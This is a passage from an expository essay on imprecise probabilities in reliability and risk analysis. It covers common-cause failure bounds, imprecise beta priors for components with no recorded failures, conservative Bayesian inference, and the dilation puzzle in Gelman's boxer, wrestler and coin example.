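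The extreme cases are also more plausible than they seem. Ferson and colleagues cite a 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues to say that common causes often dominate random hardware failures. A common cause is a single event or condition, such as a fire, a flood or a manufacturing fault, that makes several components fail. Ferson and colleagues think perfect dependence may be closer to the truth than independence when components come from one supplier and have the same repair history. For three safeguards like these, 0.05 would be a better estimate of the upper limit than 0.000125.

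### Modelling the common cause

Bayesians can include the common cause in the model. Morgan and Henrion, who wrote a 1990 textbook on uncertainty in risk analysis, recommend modelling dependence explicitly in this way. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share s of its failures comes from a cause that disables all three at once. Engineers call this a beta-factor model. The probability that all three fail is about

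s × p + ((1 − s) × p)³.

With p = 0.05 and s = 0.1, this is about 0.0051. That is 40 times the figure under independence, but only a tenth of the Fréchet limit.

Nobody knows s exactly, so a Bayesian gives it a prior. Because the first term is much larger than the second, the answer depends almost entirely on the average of that prior. An analyst whose prior averages 10% gets 0.0051, while one who uses a uniform prior from 0 to 1 gets 0.025.

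Evidence can bring the two analysts' estimates closer. Suppose engineers investigate ten failures and trace none of them to a shared cause. If the first analyst's prior was a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, the average value of s falls from 10% to 5%. The colleague's average falls from 50% to about 8%. Their estimates of the probability that all three safeguards fail are now 0.0026 and 0.0043. The ten failures do not change the Fréchet limit.

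However, an analyst who reports bounds can use the same model. If the engineers will say only that shared causes account for between 2% and 20% of failures, and that the three safeguards are equally reliable, the probability of an accident is between 0.0002 and 0.010.

| Assumption about the three safeguards | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000001 to 0.000125 |
| Shared causes behind 2% to 20% of failures | 0.0002 to 0.010 |
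| No assumption | 0 to 0.05 |

The common-cause model therefore reduces the upper limit by a factor of five without using a prior, but narrowing this interval to a single number requires one.

Modeling dependence explicitly can take a lot of work. Ferson and colleagues imagine an analyst who has to estimate the risk that an exploding rocket booster at Cape Canaveral starts a wildfire in the Everglades. The mass and surface area of the fragments are related, so the analyst needs a model of how the booster breaks up. Wind and humidity may be related too. The fire risk changes with the season, and the launch schedule may as well. The analyst would have to learn meteorology or hire a meteorologist. Any dependence left out of the model would still be unknown, so the analyst would have to assume something about it or use bounds.

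### Correlation and partial knowledge

Some analysts repeat the calculation with correlation coefficients from −1 to +1, without modeling the causes of dependence. For two events this can cover every possibility, because the correlation between them determines the probability that both happen. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.2, they fail together 1.2% of the time.

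The method does not always work for quantities that can take many values. Let X and Y each be uniform between 0 and 24, as in one of Ferson's examples, and suppose harm occurs when their sum is at least 36. Under independence, the probability of harm is 12.5%. With a correlation of −1, the sum is always 24 and harm never occurs. With a correlation of +1, X and Y are always equal, so harm occurs when both are at least 18, which happens 25% of the time.

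But the probability can be as high as 50%. If Y equals 36 − X whenever X is above 12, the sum is exactly 36 in half of all cases. A correlation of +1 pairs the highest values with each other, giving sums as high as 48 when 36 would be enough. Pairing the highest values with moderate ones brings more of the sums up to the threshold.

In a similar example from Ferson's 1996 paper, the chance that a product exceeds 14 is 6.5% under independence and about twice that with a strong positive relationship, but it could be as high as 25% if the dependence is unknown. Even a known correlation can leave considerable uncertainty. Ferson and colleagues take two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Their sum is below 14 about 12% of the time if they are independent, but the figure could be as high as 40% if they are only known to have zero correlation.

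Analysts often know something about dependence. They may be confident that it is positive, meaning that high values occur together at least as often as they would under independence. In the example with X and Y, this narrows the probability of harm from between 0 and 50% to between about 6% and 44%. For events, positive dependence means that the probability of "A and B" is at least a × b. This raises the lower limit for the three safeguards from 0 to 0.000001, but the upper limit is still 0.05. An analyst who has to show that the risk from redundant safeguards is below a limit therefore also needs to know how strong the dependence is.

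Restrictions on which values can occur together may be more useful. In *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, Ferson and Kreinovich (2006) take A between 0 and 1 and B between 1 and 11. Ordinary interval arithmetic allows every pairing and puts the product between 0 and 11. If B falls linearly from 11 to 1 as A rises from 0 to 1, the product cannot exceed 3.025.

### Several kinds of independence

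Even an analyst with good reason to assume independence has to decide what it means. With precise probabilities, two quantities are independent if their joint probabilities are the products of their separate ones. It is equivalent to say that learning one quantity does not change the probabilities for the other. With sets of distributions, these definitions are no longer equivalent. Ferson and colleagues describe four kinds of independence that matter in risk assessment:

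- **Repetition independence:** the quantities have the same unknown distribution, and their joint probabilities multiply.
- **Strong independence:** each quantity has its own unknown distribution, any combination of the permitted distributions is possible, and their joint probabilities multiply.
- **Epistemic independence:** learning one quantity does not change the bounds on expected values for the other.
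- **Random-set independence:** the masses that belief functions give to sets of values multiply, but the values inside those sets can pair up in any way.

Each definition in this list allows every joint distribution that the previous one allows, and possibly more, so random-set independence gives the widest bounds of the four. It is also often the easiest to calculate with, and the standard method for multiplying belief functions uses it.

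Ferson shows the difference with an X that lies in [−1, 1] and a Y that has half its mass on [−1, 0] and half on [0, 1]. The standard method multiplies [−1, 1] by each of Y's two intervals and gets [−1, 1] both times, so its bounds on the probability that XY exceeds 0.5 are 0 and 1.

Strong independence gives a narrower answer. The product is positive only when X and Y have the same sign. Y is positive at most half the time and negative at most half the time, and under strong independence these limits hold for every value of X. The product is therefore positive at most half the time, so the probability that it exceeds 0.5 is at most 50%.

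The standard method gives a wider answer because it allows X to be 1 whenever Y is positive and −1 whenever Y is negative. The product would then never be negative, but X and Y would not be independent in the ordinary sense. The standard bounds are still guaranteed to contain the answer under strong independence, but Ferson said in 2007 that no one had yet worked out convenient methods for finding the tighter bounds.

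Bayesians have a single definition of independence, but they can misapply it when the same unknown affects several components. Suppose three safeguards of the same design share a failure rate, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, and fail independently given that rate. Each has a 5% chance of failing, but the probability that all three fail is (0.01³ + 0.09³)/2, or 0.000365. This is almost three times 0.05³, because one failure makes it more likely that the shared rate is 0.09. An analyst who averages the rate first and then multiplies would understate the risk, even though no common event, such as a fire or flood, causes the failures.

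## Priors and bounds for a component with no recorded failures

The calculations with three safeguards used failure probabilities that someone had already estimated. For a reliable component, such an estimate often has to come from a test record with no failures. Suppose a component has passed all 100 of its tests, and its failure probability must not exceed 0.01. The observed failure rate is zero, but 100 tests can't show that the component will never fail. The estimate therefore depends on what the analyst assumed before the tests. Critics of bounds say that an interval only postpones the choice of a prior.

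### Two standard priors

Let p be the unknown probability that the component fails when someone uses it, and assume that the tests are independent once p is given. Bayesians usually give p a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

for two positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by this adds n to b and leaves a unchanged, so the posterior (the distribution after updating) is another beta distribution, with mean

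a / (a + b + n).

This mean is also the probability that the component fails the next time it is used.

The uniform prior has a = b = 1, so after 100 passes the mean is 1/102, or 0.0098. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when little is known, has a = b = 0.5 and puts more probability near 0 and 1. It gives a mean of 0.5/101, or 0.0050. The component meets the limit under both priors, but only just under the uniform one. The results differ by a factor of two because, before the tests, p had a 1% chance of being below 0.01 under the uniform prior, compared with about 6% under the Jeffreys prior.

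A stricter regulator might require 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. The component would not meet that requirement under either prior, since the chance that p is above 0.01 is 36% with the uniform prior and 16% with the Jeffreys prior.

### The imprecise beta model

Walley's 1991 book offered an alternative, the imprecise beta model, which replaces the single beta prior with a set of them. It describes each prior by its mean, t = a/(a + b), and its strength, s = a + b. After m failures in n tests, the posterior mean is

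(m + st) / (n + s).

The strength of a beta prior acts like a number of imaginary earlier tests, and its mean, t, is the share of those tests that failed. The Jeffreys prior has a strength of 1 and the uniform prior has a strength of 2. Both have a mean of 0.5.

The model fixes s but lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before any tests, the probability of failure can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, which *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) calls near-ignorance. After n tests without a failure, the probability lies between 0 and s/(n + s). For the component, with 100 such tests, the upper bound is 1/101, or 0.0099, if s = 1, and 2/102, or 0.0196, if s = 2. With s = 1, the component meets the 0.01 limit under every prior in the set. With s = 2, it meets the limit under some priors but not others, and it would take 198 tests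 without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 0.01.

The conclusion therefore depends on the analyst's choice of s. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that s is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the interval. A single passed test is enough to infer that the component almost never fails if s is close to zero, but if s has no upper limit, the set includes every possible prior and no amount of testing narrows the interval.

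Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. The argument for 1 is that the resulting bounds cover the range of answers from standard methods. In Bernard's example, a process succeeds eight times and fails twice, and the question is whether its chance of success is no more than a half. Significance tests give p-values from 1.1% to 5.5%, depending on conventions and on the rule for when to stop collecting data. The answers from the standard Bayesian priors lie in the same range, and the bounds with s = 1 match its two ends exactly. The argument for 2 comes mainly from problems with many possible outcomes rather than two. Bernard considers the question unsettled and wants a principle that would set an upper limit on s.

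Analysts still often choose a prior strength of 2. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which predicts how AI systems will perform on test items, uses a single prior with its strength fixed at 2 and its mean taken from public test results.

Engineering data can make a value of 2 look like a poor choice. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) consider a system of four redundant components with 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed in the other. The analyst wants the probability that a failure event disables all four. A uniform prior gives 0.025, while a prior designed to add as little information as possible to the analyst's expected values gives 0.001. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat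 alarming".

They also reject s = 2 for this problem. With s = 2, the 36 events cut the analyst's prior expectation for all four failing from 0.005 to less than 0.0003, which they consider too large a change when nobody has seen such an event. They suggest asking the analyst how many single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. In their example the answer is 10, and they let s range from 1 to 10. The probability that all four fail then lies between 0.00014 and 0.0011.

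An engineer who gave the same answer about the component would have s = 10 and an upper limit of 10/110, or 0.091, nine times the risk limit. The critics are therefore right about the component. The analyst no longer has to choose a prior mean, but whether the component meets the risk limit depends on the choice of s, which can't be determined from the test record.

The verdict changes with s here but not between the two Bayesian priors, partly because of where the limit happens to lie. If the limit were 0.007, the component would pass under the Jeffreys prior and fail under the uniform one. The interval would include values on both sides of the limit for s = 1, s = 2 and s = 10, so the analyst would report that the tests had not settled the question.

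Collecting more data usually makes the choice of prior less important, but 100 tests may be enough for one limit on p and far too few for another. Bernard's example again has 100 trials without a failure, but asks whether p is above 0.001. With s = 1, the probability that p exceeds this limit ranges from 0 to 0.905. Bernard uses this to rebut the common claim that all the standard priors give similar answers once the sample is large. A component with p = 0.001 would pass all 100 tests about 90% of the time, so passing them is weak evidence about whether p is above or below that value.

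*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. A clean record is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. For the component, 100 passes cut the odds that p is 0.01 rather than 0.005 by about 40%, but cut the odds that p is 0.001 rather than 0.0005 by only 5%.

### Two numbers where one was hard

Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, illustrate the objection with an analyst who knows little about a quantity x except that it is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The analyst could give the five values probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, but would probably feel that these figures were somewhat arbitrary. If the analyst instead says that the probability of x = 3 is between 0.2 and 0.5, they have to choose two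 numbers when they already struggled to choose one. Flage and colleagues call this a "double source of arbitrariness".

They also find such an interval hard to interpret. It means that the analyst considers x = 3 more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of five, less likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of two, and is not willing to be more specific. In their experience, assessors need a lot of training to think this way, and many don't see what they gain from it.

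The complaint about two numbers applies to the imprecise beta model when the analyst puts limits on t, because each component then needs a lower and an upper value for t, and possibly for s as well. It does not apply to the near-ignorance version, which needs only s, while a precise beta prior needs both s and t.

Flage and colleagues accept that a single subjective probability may be enough when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision, since that person is acting on their own beliefs. They do not conclude that it is always enough. In practice, analysts usually assess the risk and somebody else, such as a minister or a regulator, decides. The decision-maker then relies on the analysts' beliefs without knowing what supports them. For example, two analysts can both report a probability of 0.01 when one has reliable models and plenty of data and the other has neither.

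They advise keeping the exact probability when knowledge is poor and has no clear structure, and reporting the strength of that knowledge beside it. They count knowledge as weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. They also advise checking how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. They would add intervals only when the form of the information supports them, such as when an expert can state upper limits but nothing else.

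An analyst could report 0.0098 for the component and explain that it rests on 100 tests and a uniform prior, which tells the regulator more than the number alone. But with a limit of 0.01, the regulator also needs to know whether different assumptions would change the figure to 0.02 or to 0.09. The calculations with s = 2 and s = 10 show this, unlike a label such as "weak". Flage and colleagues mention Lindley's suggestion that analysts could write 1/2 for a probability based on little evidence and 100/200 for one based on a lot, but they point out that this also requires two numbers.

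### Bounds with evidence behind them

An interval is easier to defend if it comes from something other than the analyst's intuition. Flage and colleagues concede that experts may sometimes agree on an interval when they can't agree on a single figure. Suppose everyone accepts that the component's failure probability rises with temperature, from 0.002 at 40°C to 0.008 at 60°C, and that a thermostat keeps it within this range. The engineers may disagree about how often it runs hot, but they can all accept a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.008. The whole interval is below the limit, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. Flage and colleagues warn that such intervals can be very wide.

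Records can supply bounds too. Troffaes and colleagues give an example in which two identical power lines serve a group of customers, who lose power when both fail. The figures are fictional but typical of north-east England. In national statistics, the failure rate of such lines is within 50% of 0.35 a year, and 10% to 20% of failures affect both lines. Over 12 years, engineers recorded 11 failures on this pair, three of which affected both lines. Combining the national bounds with the local record gives between 0.19 and 0.24 double failures a year. The analysts still had to choose how quickly to move away from the national figures, but their choice had little effect on the result.

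The same approach helps with the component. In the near-ignorance version, the upper limit comes from priors with t close to 1, which assume that the component fails almost every time. Suppose records of similar components justify a prior mean of at most 0.05. The upper limits after 100 passes are then much lower:

| Strength s | Any prior mean from 0 to 1 | Prior mean at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
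| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0196 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0045 |

With this one piece of evidence, the component meets the limit for every s up to 25, so the choice of s now hardly matters, although it determined the verdict under near-ignorance.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed this idea under the name conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the parts of a prior that evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior with those parts could give. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that assessors can more easily justify one statement, such as 90% confidence that a failure probability is below 0.001, than a complete distribution.

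Combined with that statement, the 100 tests greatly lower the upper bound on the probability of failure. Before the tests, the worst prior that fits the statement puts 90% of its probability on p = 0.001 and the other 10% on certain failure, so the probability of failure could be as high as 0.101. But a component that was certain to fail would not have passed a single test. After 100 passes, the worst prior puts the 10% on a p of about 0.011, which is high enough to raise the probability of failure but low enough for the component to have a reasonable chance of passing every test. The probability of failure is then at most 0.0014, a seventh of the limit. The component would meet the limit even if the assessor had only 15% confidence that p was below 0.001.

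These extreme priors restrict p to two exact values, though nobody believes it must be one of them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a general solution for such problems in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They say the priors are cautious readings of the evidence that are consistent with the assessor's actual beliefs but do not describe them.

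Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. If the regulator asks how likely it is that p exceeds 0.01, the worst prior puts the 10% just above 0.01, and the probability after 100 passes is about 4%. The component would therefore meet the stricter demand for 95% confidence. It failed that demand under both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors, so one well-supported statement about p is more useful here than a complete distribution chosen to represent ignorance.

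The assessor still needs grounds for that statement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows a partial prior only where evidence from before the tests justifies it. That evidence can mislead. Zhang and Shields (2017), in *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities*, study the buckling of a metal plate with only a few measurements of the material. They try priors from earlier published studies, some of which were not quite appropriate for this material. An inappropriate prior could bias the results even after a lot of new data, and the resulting bounds on the plate's behaviour could exclude the true probability. An upper limit of 0.05 based on a different model of component could fail in the same way.

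Bounds on the prior also do not account for uncertainty about the model's other assumptions. All the figures for the component assume independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly.

### Robust Bayesian analysis

Many Bayesians already use sets of priors. In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst updates several reasonable priors on the same data and checks whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion changes, the data are not enough to settle the decision; otherwise, the choice among those priors doesn't matter for it. The imprecise beta model uses the same calculations, so a Bayesian who accepts this practice can't object to how the bounds are computed.

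Robust Bayesians and Walley interpret a set of priors differently. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann (2008), in *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating*, explain that a robust Bayesian assumes that one prior captures the analyst's beliefs perfectly but may be hard to find. On Walley's view, there may be no such prior, and no single prior in the set has to describe the analyst's knowledge reasonably well.

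This difference can change the verdict on the component. A robust Bayesian would include only priors that someone might actually hold, such as the uniform and Jeffreys priors. These give failure probabilities from 0.0050 to 0.0098, so the component meets the limit under all of them. An analyst who follows Walley with s = 2 also includes priors that assume the component nearly always fails, which raise the upper bound to 0.0196, above the limit. The robust Bayesian would discard these priors because no engineer believes them. The other analyst keeps them because excluding them requires knowledge about the component, and the model is meant to represent having none.

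If such knowledge exists, the robust Bayesian is right that the analyst should use it, and the near-ignorance interval is too wide. Without it, the robust Bayesian's result is less secure than it looks, because the uniform and Jeffreys priors both have a mean of 0.5 and their agreement does not show what a prior with a higher mean would give. A beta prior with a strength of 2 and a mean of 0.6 gives 0.0118, which is over the limit.

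Salako and Muhammad point out that robust analysis uses a set of priors to examine the gap between the highest and lowest results, while conservative Bayesian inference uses one to check only whether the worst result is acceptable. They describe the conservative approach as a special case of gamma-maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst expected value over the credal set is best. They also show that the worst result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. Precise and imprecise analyses can therefore be two ends of a scale, and an analyst can specify only as much of the prior as the evidence supports.

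Aughenbaugh and Herrmann give another reason for keeping the set. A uniform prior can mean that nobody knows anything about p, or that careful work has shown that all its values are equally likely. In a large project, a manager should respond differently to these two cases. In the first, a colleague may have the missing knowledge, or a few tests may supply it. In the second, more study of the same question would be wasteful. A single distribution for p does not show which case applies. A Bayesian could record the difference in a larger model, for instance by stating how much tests of similar components would change the prior, but this takes more judgements than the uniform prior was meant to require.

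### Choosing which component to test

Aughenbaugh and Herrmann also tested whether the two methods lead to different actions. Their example is a system with three components, A, B and C, which fails if A fails or if B and C both fail. A designer can run at most 12 more tests and has to decide which components to test.

In the precise version, the prior means are 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for C, and B's prior is much weaker than the others. The system's failure probability is then 0.22. In the imprecise version, the prior means are 0.15 to 0.20 for A, 0.15 to 0.55 for B and 0.55 to 0.60 for C, so the system's failure probability is between 0.22 and 0.46. For each of seven test plans, Aughenbaugh and Herrmann calculated the effect of every possible set of results. They looked at the variance, which measures how spread out a distribution for the system's failure probability is, and at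 the width of the interval for its mean. The worst outcomes for four of the plans were:

| Plan | Variance, precise priors | Variance, imprecise priors | Width of interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.244 |
| 12 tests of A | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.252 |
| 12 tests of B | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.149 |
| 12 tests of C | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.311 |
| 6 tests each of A and B | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.195 |

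Testing A is slightly better than testing B with precise priors, but testing B is clearly better with imprecise ones, because most of the width of the system's interval comes from B's range of 0.15 to 0.55, which tests of A don't narrow. If A passes all 12 tests, the system's interval becomes slightly wider, because the system's reliability then depends more on B and C.

In another version, C was much more reliable, with a mean failure probability of 0.15 in the precise analysis and 0.15 to 0.20 in the imprecise one. B then mattered less, because C would usually keep working if B failed. Tests of A had a lower worst-case variance than tests of B under both methods.

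The reversal in the first version does not prove that the imprecise method is better. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann did not assign costs to the tests or value to the information, and they had no true failure probability to check the results against. Also, the precise analysis put B's mean at 0.15, the bottom of its range in the imprecise analysis. A Bayesian who thought B's mean could be anything up to 0.55 would have little reason to choose 0.15. If the precise priors instead use the midpoint of every range, uncertainty about B contributes about 1.5 times as much to the system's variance as uncertainty about A, so a Bayesian would also want to test B.

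The choice of test therefore depended more on where the analyst placed B's prior than on whether the analyst used bounds, though the bounds did reveal this dependence. The precise analysis attributed 48% of the variance to A and 46% to B, and gave no sign that another reasonable prior would change the order. In the imprecise analysis, A's share ranged from 14% to 72% and B's from 24% to 70%.

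## Updating on a coin flip and a fight

New evidence usually narrows an interval, though in the last example the system's interval widened slightly after component A passed twelve tests. Some evidence widens an interval whatever the result. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a small example of this in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip* (2006).

The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let Y be 1 if the boxer wins and 0 if the wrestler does. A witness who saw both events says only that X = Y, so either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

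### Three answers

A Bayesian needs a probability π that the boxer wins. If the coin and the fight are independent, the probability of heads and a win for the boxer is ½ × π, and the probability of tails and a win for the wrestler is ½ × (1 − π). These add up to ½ for any π, so

p(heads given X = Y) = ½π / ½ = π.

Given the report, the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won, so the probability that the boxer won is also π. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either fighter sets π to ½, and the report then changes neither probability. Gelman found this awkward because it treats a fight that nobody understands exactly like a coin known to be fair.

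An analyst with a credal set can include every π from 0 to 1. Before the report, every member of the set gives heads a probability of ½. Afterwards, each member gives heads its own value of π, so the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. The interval for the boxer is 0 to 1 both before and after, so the analyst has learned nothing about the fight and seems to have lost all knowledge of the coin.

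With belief functions, the coin justifies a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, and neither mass favours a fighter. The witness's report puts a mass of 1 on the set {heads and boxer, tails and wrestler}. Dempster's rule intersects each of the coin's two sets with this one, which leaves a single outcome in each case:

| Set of outcomes | Mass before | Mass after |
|---|---|---|
| {heads and boxer, heads and wrestler} | 0.5 | 0 |
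| {tails and boxer, tails and wrestler} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {heads and boxer} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {tails and wrestler} | 0 | 0.5 |

None of the masses conflict, so the rule's disputed rescaling step has no effect. The coin's probability stays at ½, but the belief that the boxer won rises from 0 to ½ and the plausibility of that outcome falls from 1 to ½, so total ignorance about the fight has become a precise probability.

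Gelman was satisfied with neither result, but did not treat the example as a reason to dismiss credal sets or belief functions altogether.

### When dilation occurs

Statisticians call the coin's change from ½ to [0, 1] dilation. I. J. Good pointed out the phenomenon in 1974, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied the conditions for it. A question strictly dilates an event A if, for every answer B that it could have,

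lower(A given B) < lower(A) ≤ upper(A) < upper(A given B).

The coin meets this definition. If the witness had said that X and Y differ, the probability of heads would have been 1 − π under each member of the credal set, and its interval would again have been 0 to 1.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation can happen only if the credal set contains a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. In Gelman's example, that is the member with π = ½. When all the members give the event the same prior probability, as they do for the coin, dilation occurs exactly when the same answer raises that probability under some members and lowers it under others. After a match, the probability of heads rises under a member with π = 0.7 and falls under one with π = 0.4.

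Some knowledge of the fighters can therefore prevent dilation:

| Boxer's chance of winning | Heads, if X = Y | Heads, if X ≠ Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In the last row, everyone agrees that the boxer is the favourite. The witness's two possible answers then move the probability of heads away from ½ in opposite directions, so the report is useful.

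### The case against dilation

Critics think a method has gone wrong if a person can know in advance that any answer will leave them less informed. If the analyst will have no idea about the coin tomorrow, whatever the witness says, it is hard to justify a probability of ½ today. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that the earlier probability looks too precise, the later one too imprecise, or both. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, add that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

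In a risk assessment, dilation could undo a finding that an activity is acceptably safe. Suppose heads means an accident, and the regulator accepts an accident probability of up to 0.6. The activity meets that limit before the witness speaks. After either report, the probability interval runs from 0 to 1, so the assessment can no longer show whether the activity meets the limit, even though the report seemed to be mostly about the fight.

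### Unknown relevance

The main reply is that the report does bear on the coin. If everyone knew that the boxer wins 90% of such fights, a Bayesian would agree that a match makes heads 90% likely. The report is irrelevant to the coin only if π is exactly ½. A critic who insists that the probability of heads must stay at ½ is therefore assuming even odds for the fight, which the credal set was meant to avoid.

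Bradley (2019) makes this argument with a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias. Learning that the two coins landed the same way up feels irrelevant to how the fair coin landed. Bradley argues that it is relevant, but in a way nobody knows, and cites four papers that defend dilation as the correct response to such evidence.

The two intervals also make the loss look worse than it is. Each member of the credal set gives heads a probability of π after a match and 1 − π after a mismatch, which average to ½. The update moves some members toward 0 and others toward 1, but it makes none of them less certain about the coin. Reporting "0 to 1" twice leaves out the fact that each member's two probabilities sum to 1, just as separate intervals for blue and yellow left out their fixed sum in Ellsberg's urn.

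Dilation seems more natural when the analyst sees the coin instead of hearing from a witness. Before the toss, the chance that X will equal Y is ½ for every π, because the fair coin is equally likely to match either result of the fight. That ½ comes entirely from the randomness of the toss, which is gone once the coin has landed. If it landed heads, X equals Y only if the boxer wins, and nobody knows the chance of that. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* presents this version of the puzzle with two coins, and the chance of a match dilates from ½ to [0, 1].

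Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* gives a similar example from a clinical trial. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, are equally likely to get treatment I, and whoever doesn't get it gets treatment II. Before the assignment, Oreta has a ½ chance of improving more than Tang, by symmetry. Afterward, the probability depends on how the treatments compare in these two patients, and a doctor who knows nothing about that can only say it is between 0 and 1. Few people would want the doctor to keep saying ½ just because the treatments were assigned at random.

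This reply defends the calculation, but to get a useful interval, an analyst has to learn something about the unknown part. Suppose engineers know that a relay fails 1% of the time, have no information about a new valve, and are confident that the two fail independently. A light shows only whether both are in the same state, working or failed. Whichever result it shows, the relay's failure probability dilates from 1% to the full range of 0% to 100%. If records show that the valve fails at most 5% of the time, the dilation disappears. The relay's failure probability is then at most 0.05% if the light shows the same state, and at least 16% if it shows different states.

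Bradley thinks dilation is less of a problem when engineers check a computer model than when a person is forming beliefs. If nobody knows whether two inputs are positively or negatively related, the engineers want to see how the system could respond in either case. The same reasoning supports Fréchet bounds, and in both cases the result may be too wide to act on.

### A distribution for the boxer's chances

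Bayesians can avoid dilation and still treat the fight differently from the coin. In a 2011 blog post, *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*, Gelman published an objection from a reader, Mike Grosskopf. Grosskopf separated the question of who won from what chance the boxer had going into the fight. A Bayesian can describe that chance, π, with a distribution, such as a uniform one from 0 to 1. Since a match has a probability of ½ for every π, the witness's report leaves this distribution unchanged. The Bayesian gives the boxer a ½ chance of having won and is as unsure as before about how good the boxer is.

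The difference between the coin and the fight appears once there is direct evidence about the outcome. If the witness says that the boxer won, the distribution of π, initially uniform, shifts towards higher values, and the chance that the boxer would win a rematch under the same conditions rises to 2/3. A coin known to be fair still has a 1/2 chance of heads after landing heads once. This answers part of Gelman's complaint that the Bayesian treats the fight exactly like the coin.

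Gelman did not answer Grosskopf's objection, and added only that the example came from discussions with Augustine Kong in about 1988. Grosskopf's answer depends on the prior. A distribution for π with a mean of 0.7 would move the coin's probability to 0.7 after a match, so it stays at ½ only because the uniform distribution treats the fighters symmetrically. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* also adds levels of uncertainty above the credal set. Its model allows dilation at the lower levels but effectively removes it from the probabilities that follow from the highest level. This result rests partly on a conjecture.

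### What the witness meant

The belief function's answer has the opposite fault, which Gong and Meng call contraction. The interval for the boxer shrinks from [0, 1] to ½ whether the witness reports X = Y or X ≠ Y. But if either report would justify ½, the analyst could have reached ½ without a witness, by imagining the report.

The result also matches the answer of a Bayesian who assumed even odds for the fight. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, both analyses would give the boxer a 90% chance after learning that the coin and fight outcomes matched. An analyst who chose belief functions to avoid assuming even odds would therefore get the same answer as one who assumed them. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) calls it completely unrealistic to think that data could take someone from complete ignorance to a precise and reliable conclusion.

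Gong and Meng defend the interval from 0 to 1 for one reading of the witness's report, that the coin and the fight happened to come out the same way. Nobody then knows how the two are related, so the interval is reasonable. The witness might instead somehow know that the coin decides the fight, so that heads makes the boxer win. The fight then has the same even odds as the coin, and ½ is right for both events.

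On the second reading, X = Y is a rule about how the world works, so X ≠ Y could not have happened. The objection that both reports lead to ½ then no longer applies, because the reports belong to two different models and are not two possible answers to one question. Gong and Meng connect this with Shafer's 1985 point that updating needs a protocol, a statement of what a person could have learned as well as what they did learn.

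Gelman's story fits the first reading better. A witness who watched a toss and a fight would normally be reporting a coincidence, and Gong and Meng expect most people to understand it that way. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) likewise concludes that conditionalising the whole credal set gives the right result here, and attributes the difficulty to how Gelman set up the problem. The example shows why an analyst using Dempster's rule needs to check whether a source describes a mechanism or an observation, because the masses are the same in both cases.

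### Trading one fault for another

*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) holds that no single operation counts as "the" update of an imprecise model. Gong and Meng compare three:

- **The generalised Bayes rule** conditionalises every member of the credal set and reports the lowest and highest results.
- **Dempster's rule** keeps every mass that is compatible with the evidence, cuts its set down to the part that agrees with the evidence, and rescales.
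- **The geometric rule** keeps only the masses whose sets lie entirely inside the evidence, and rescales those.

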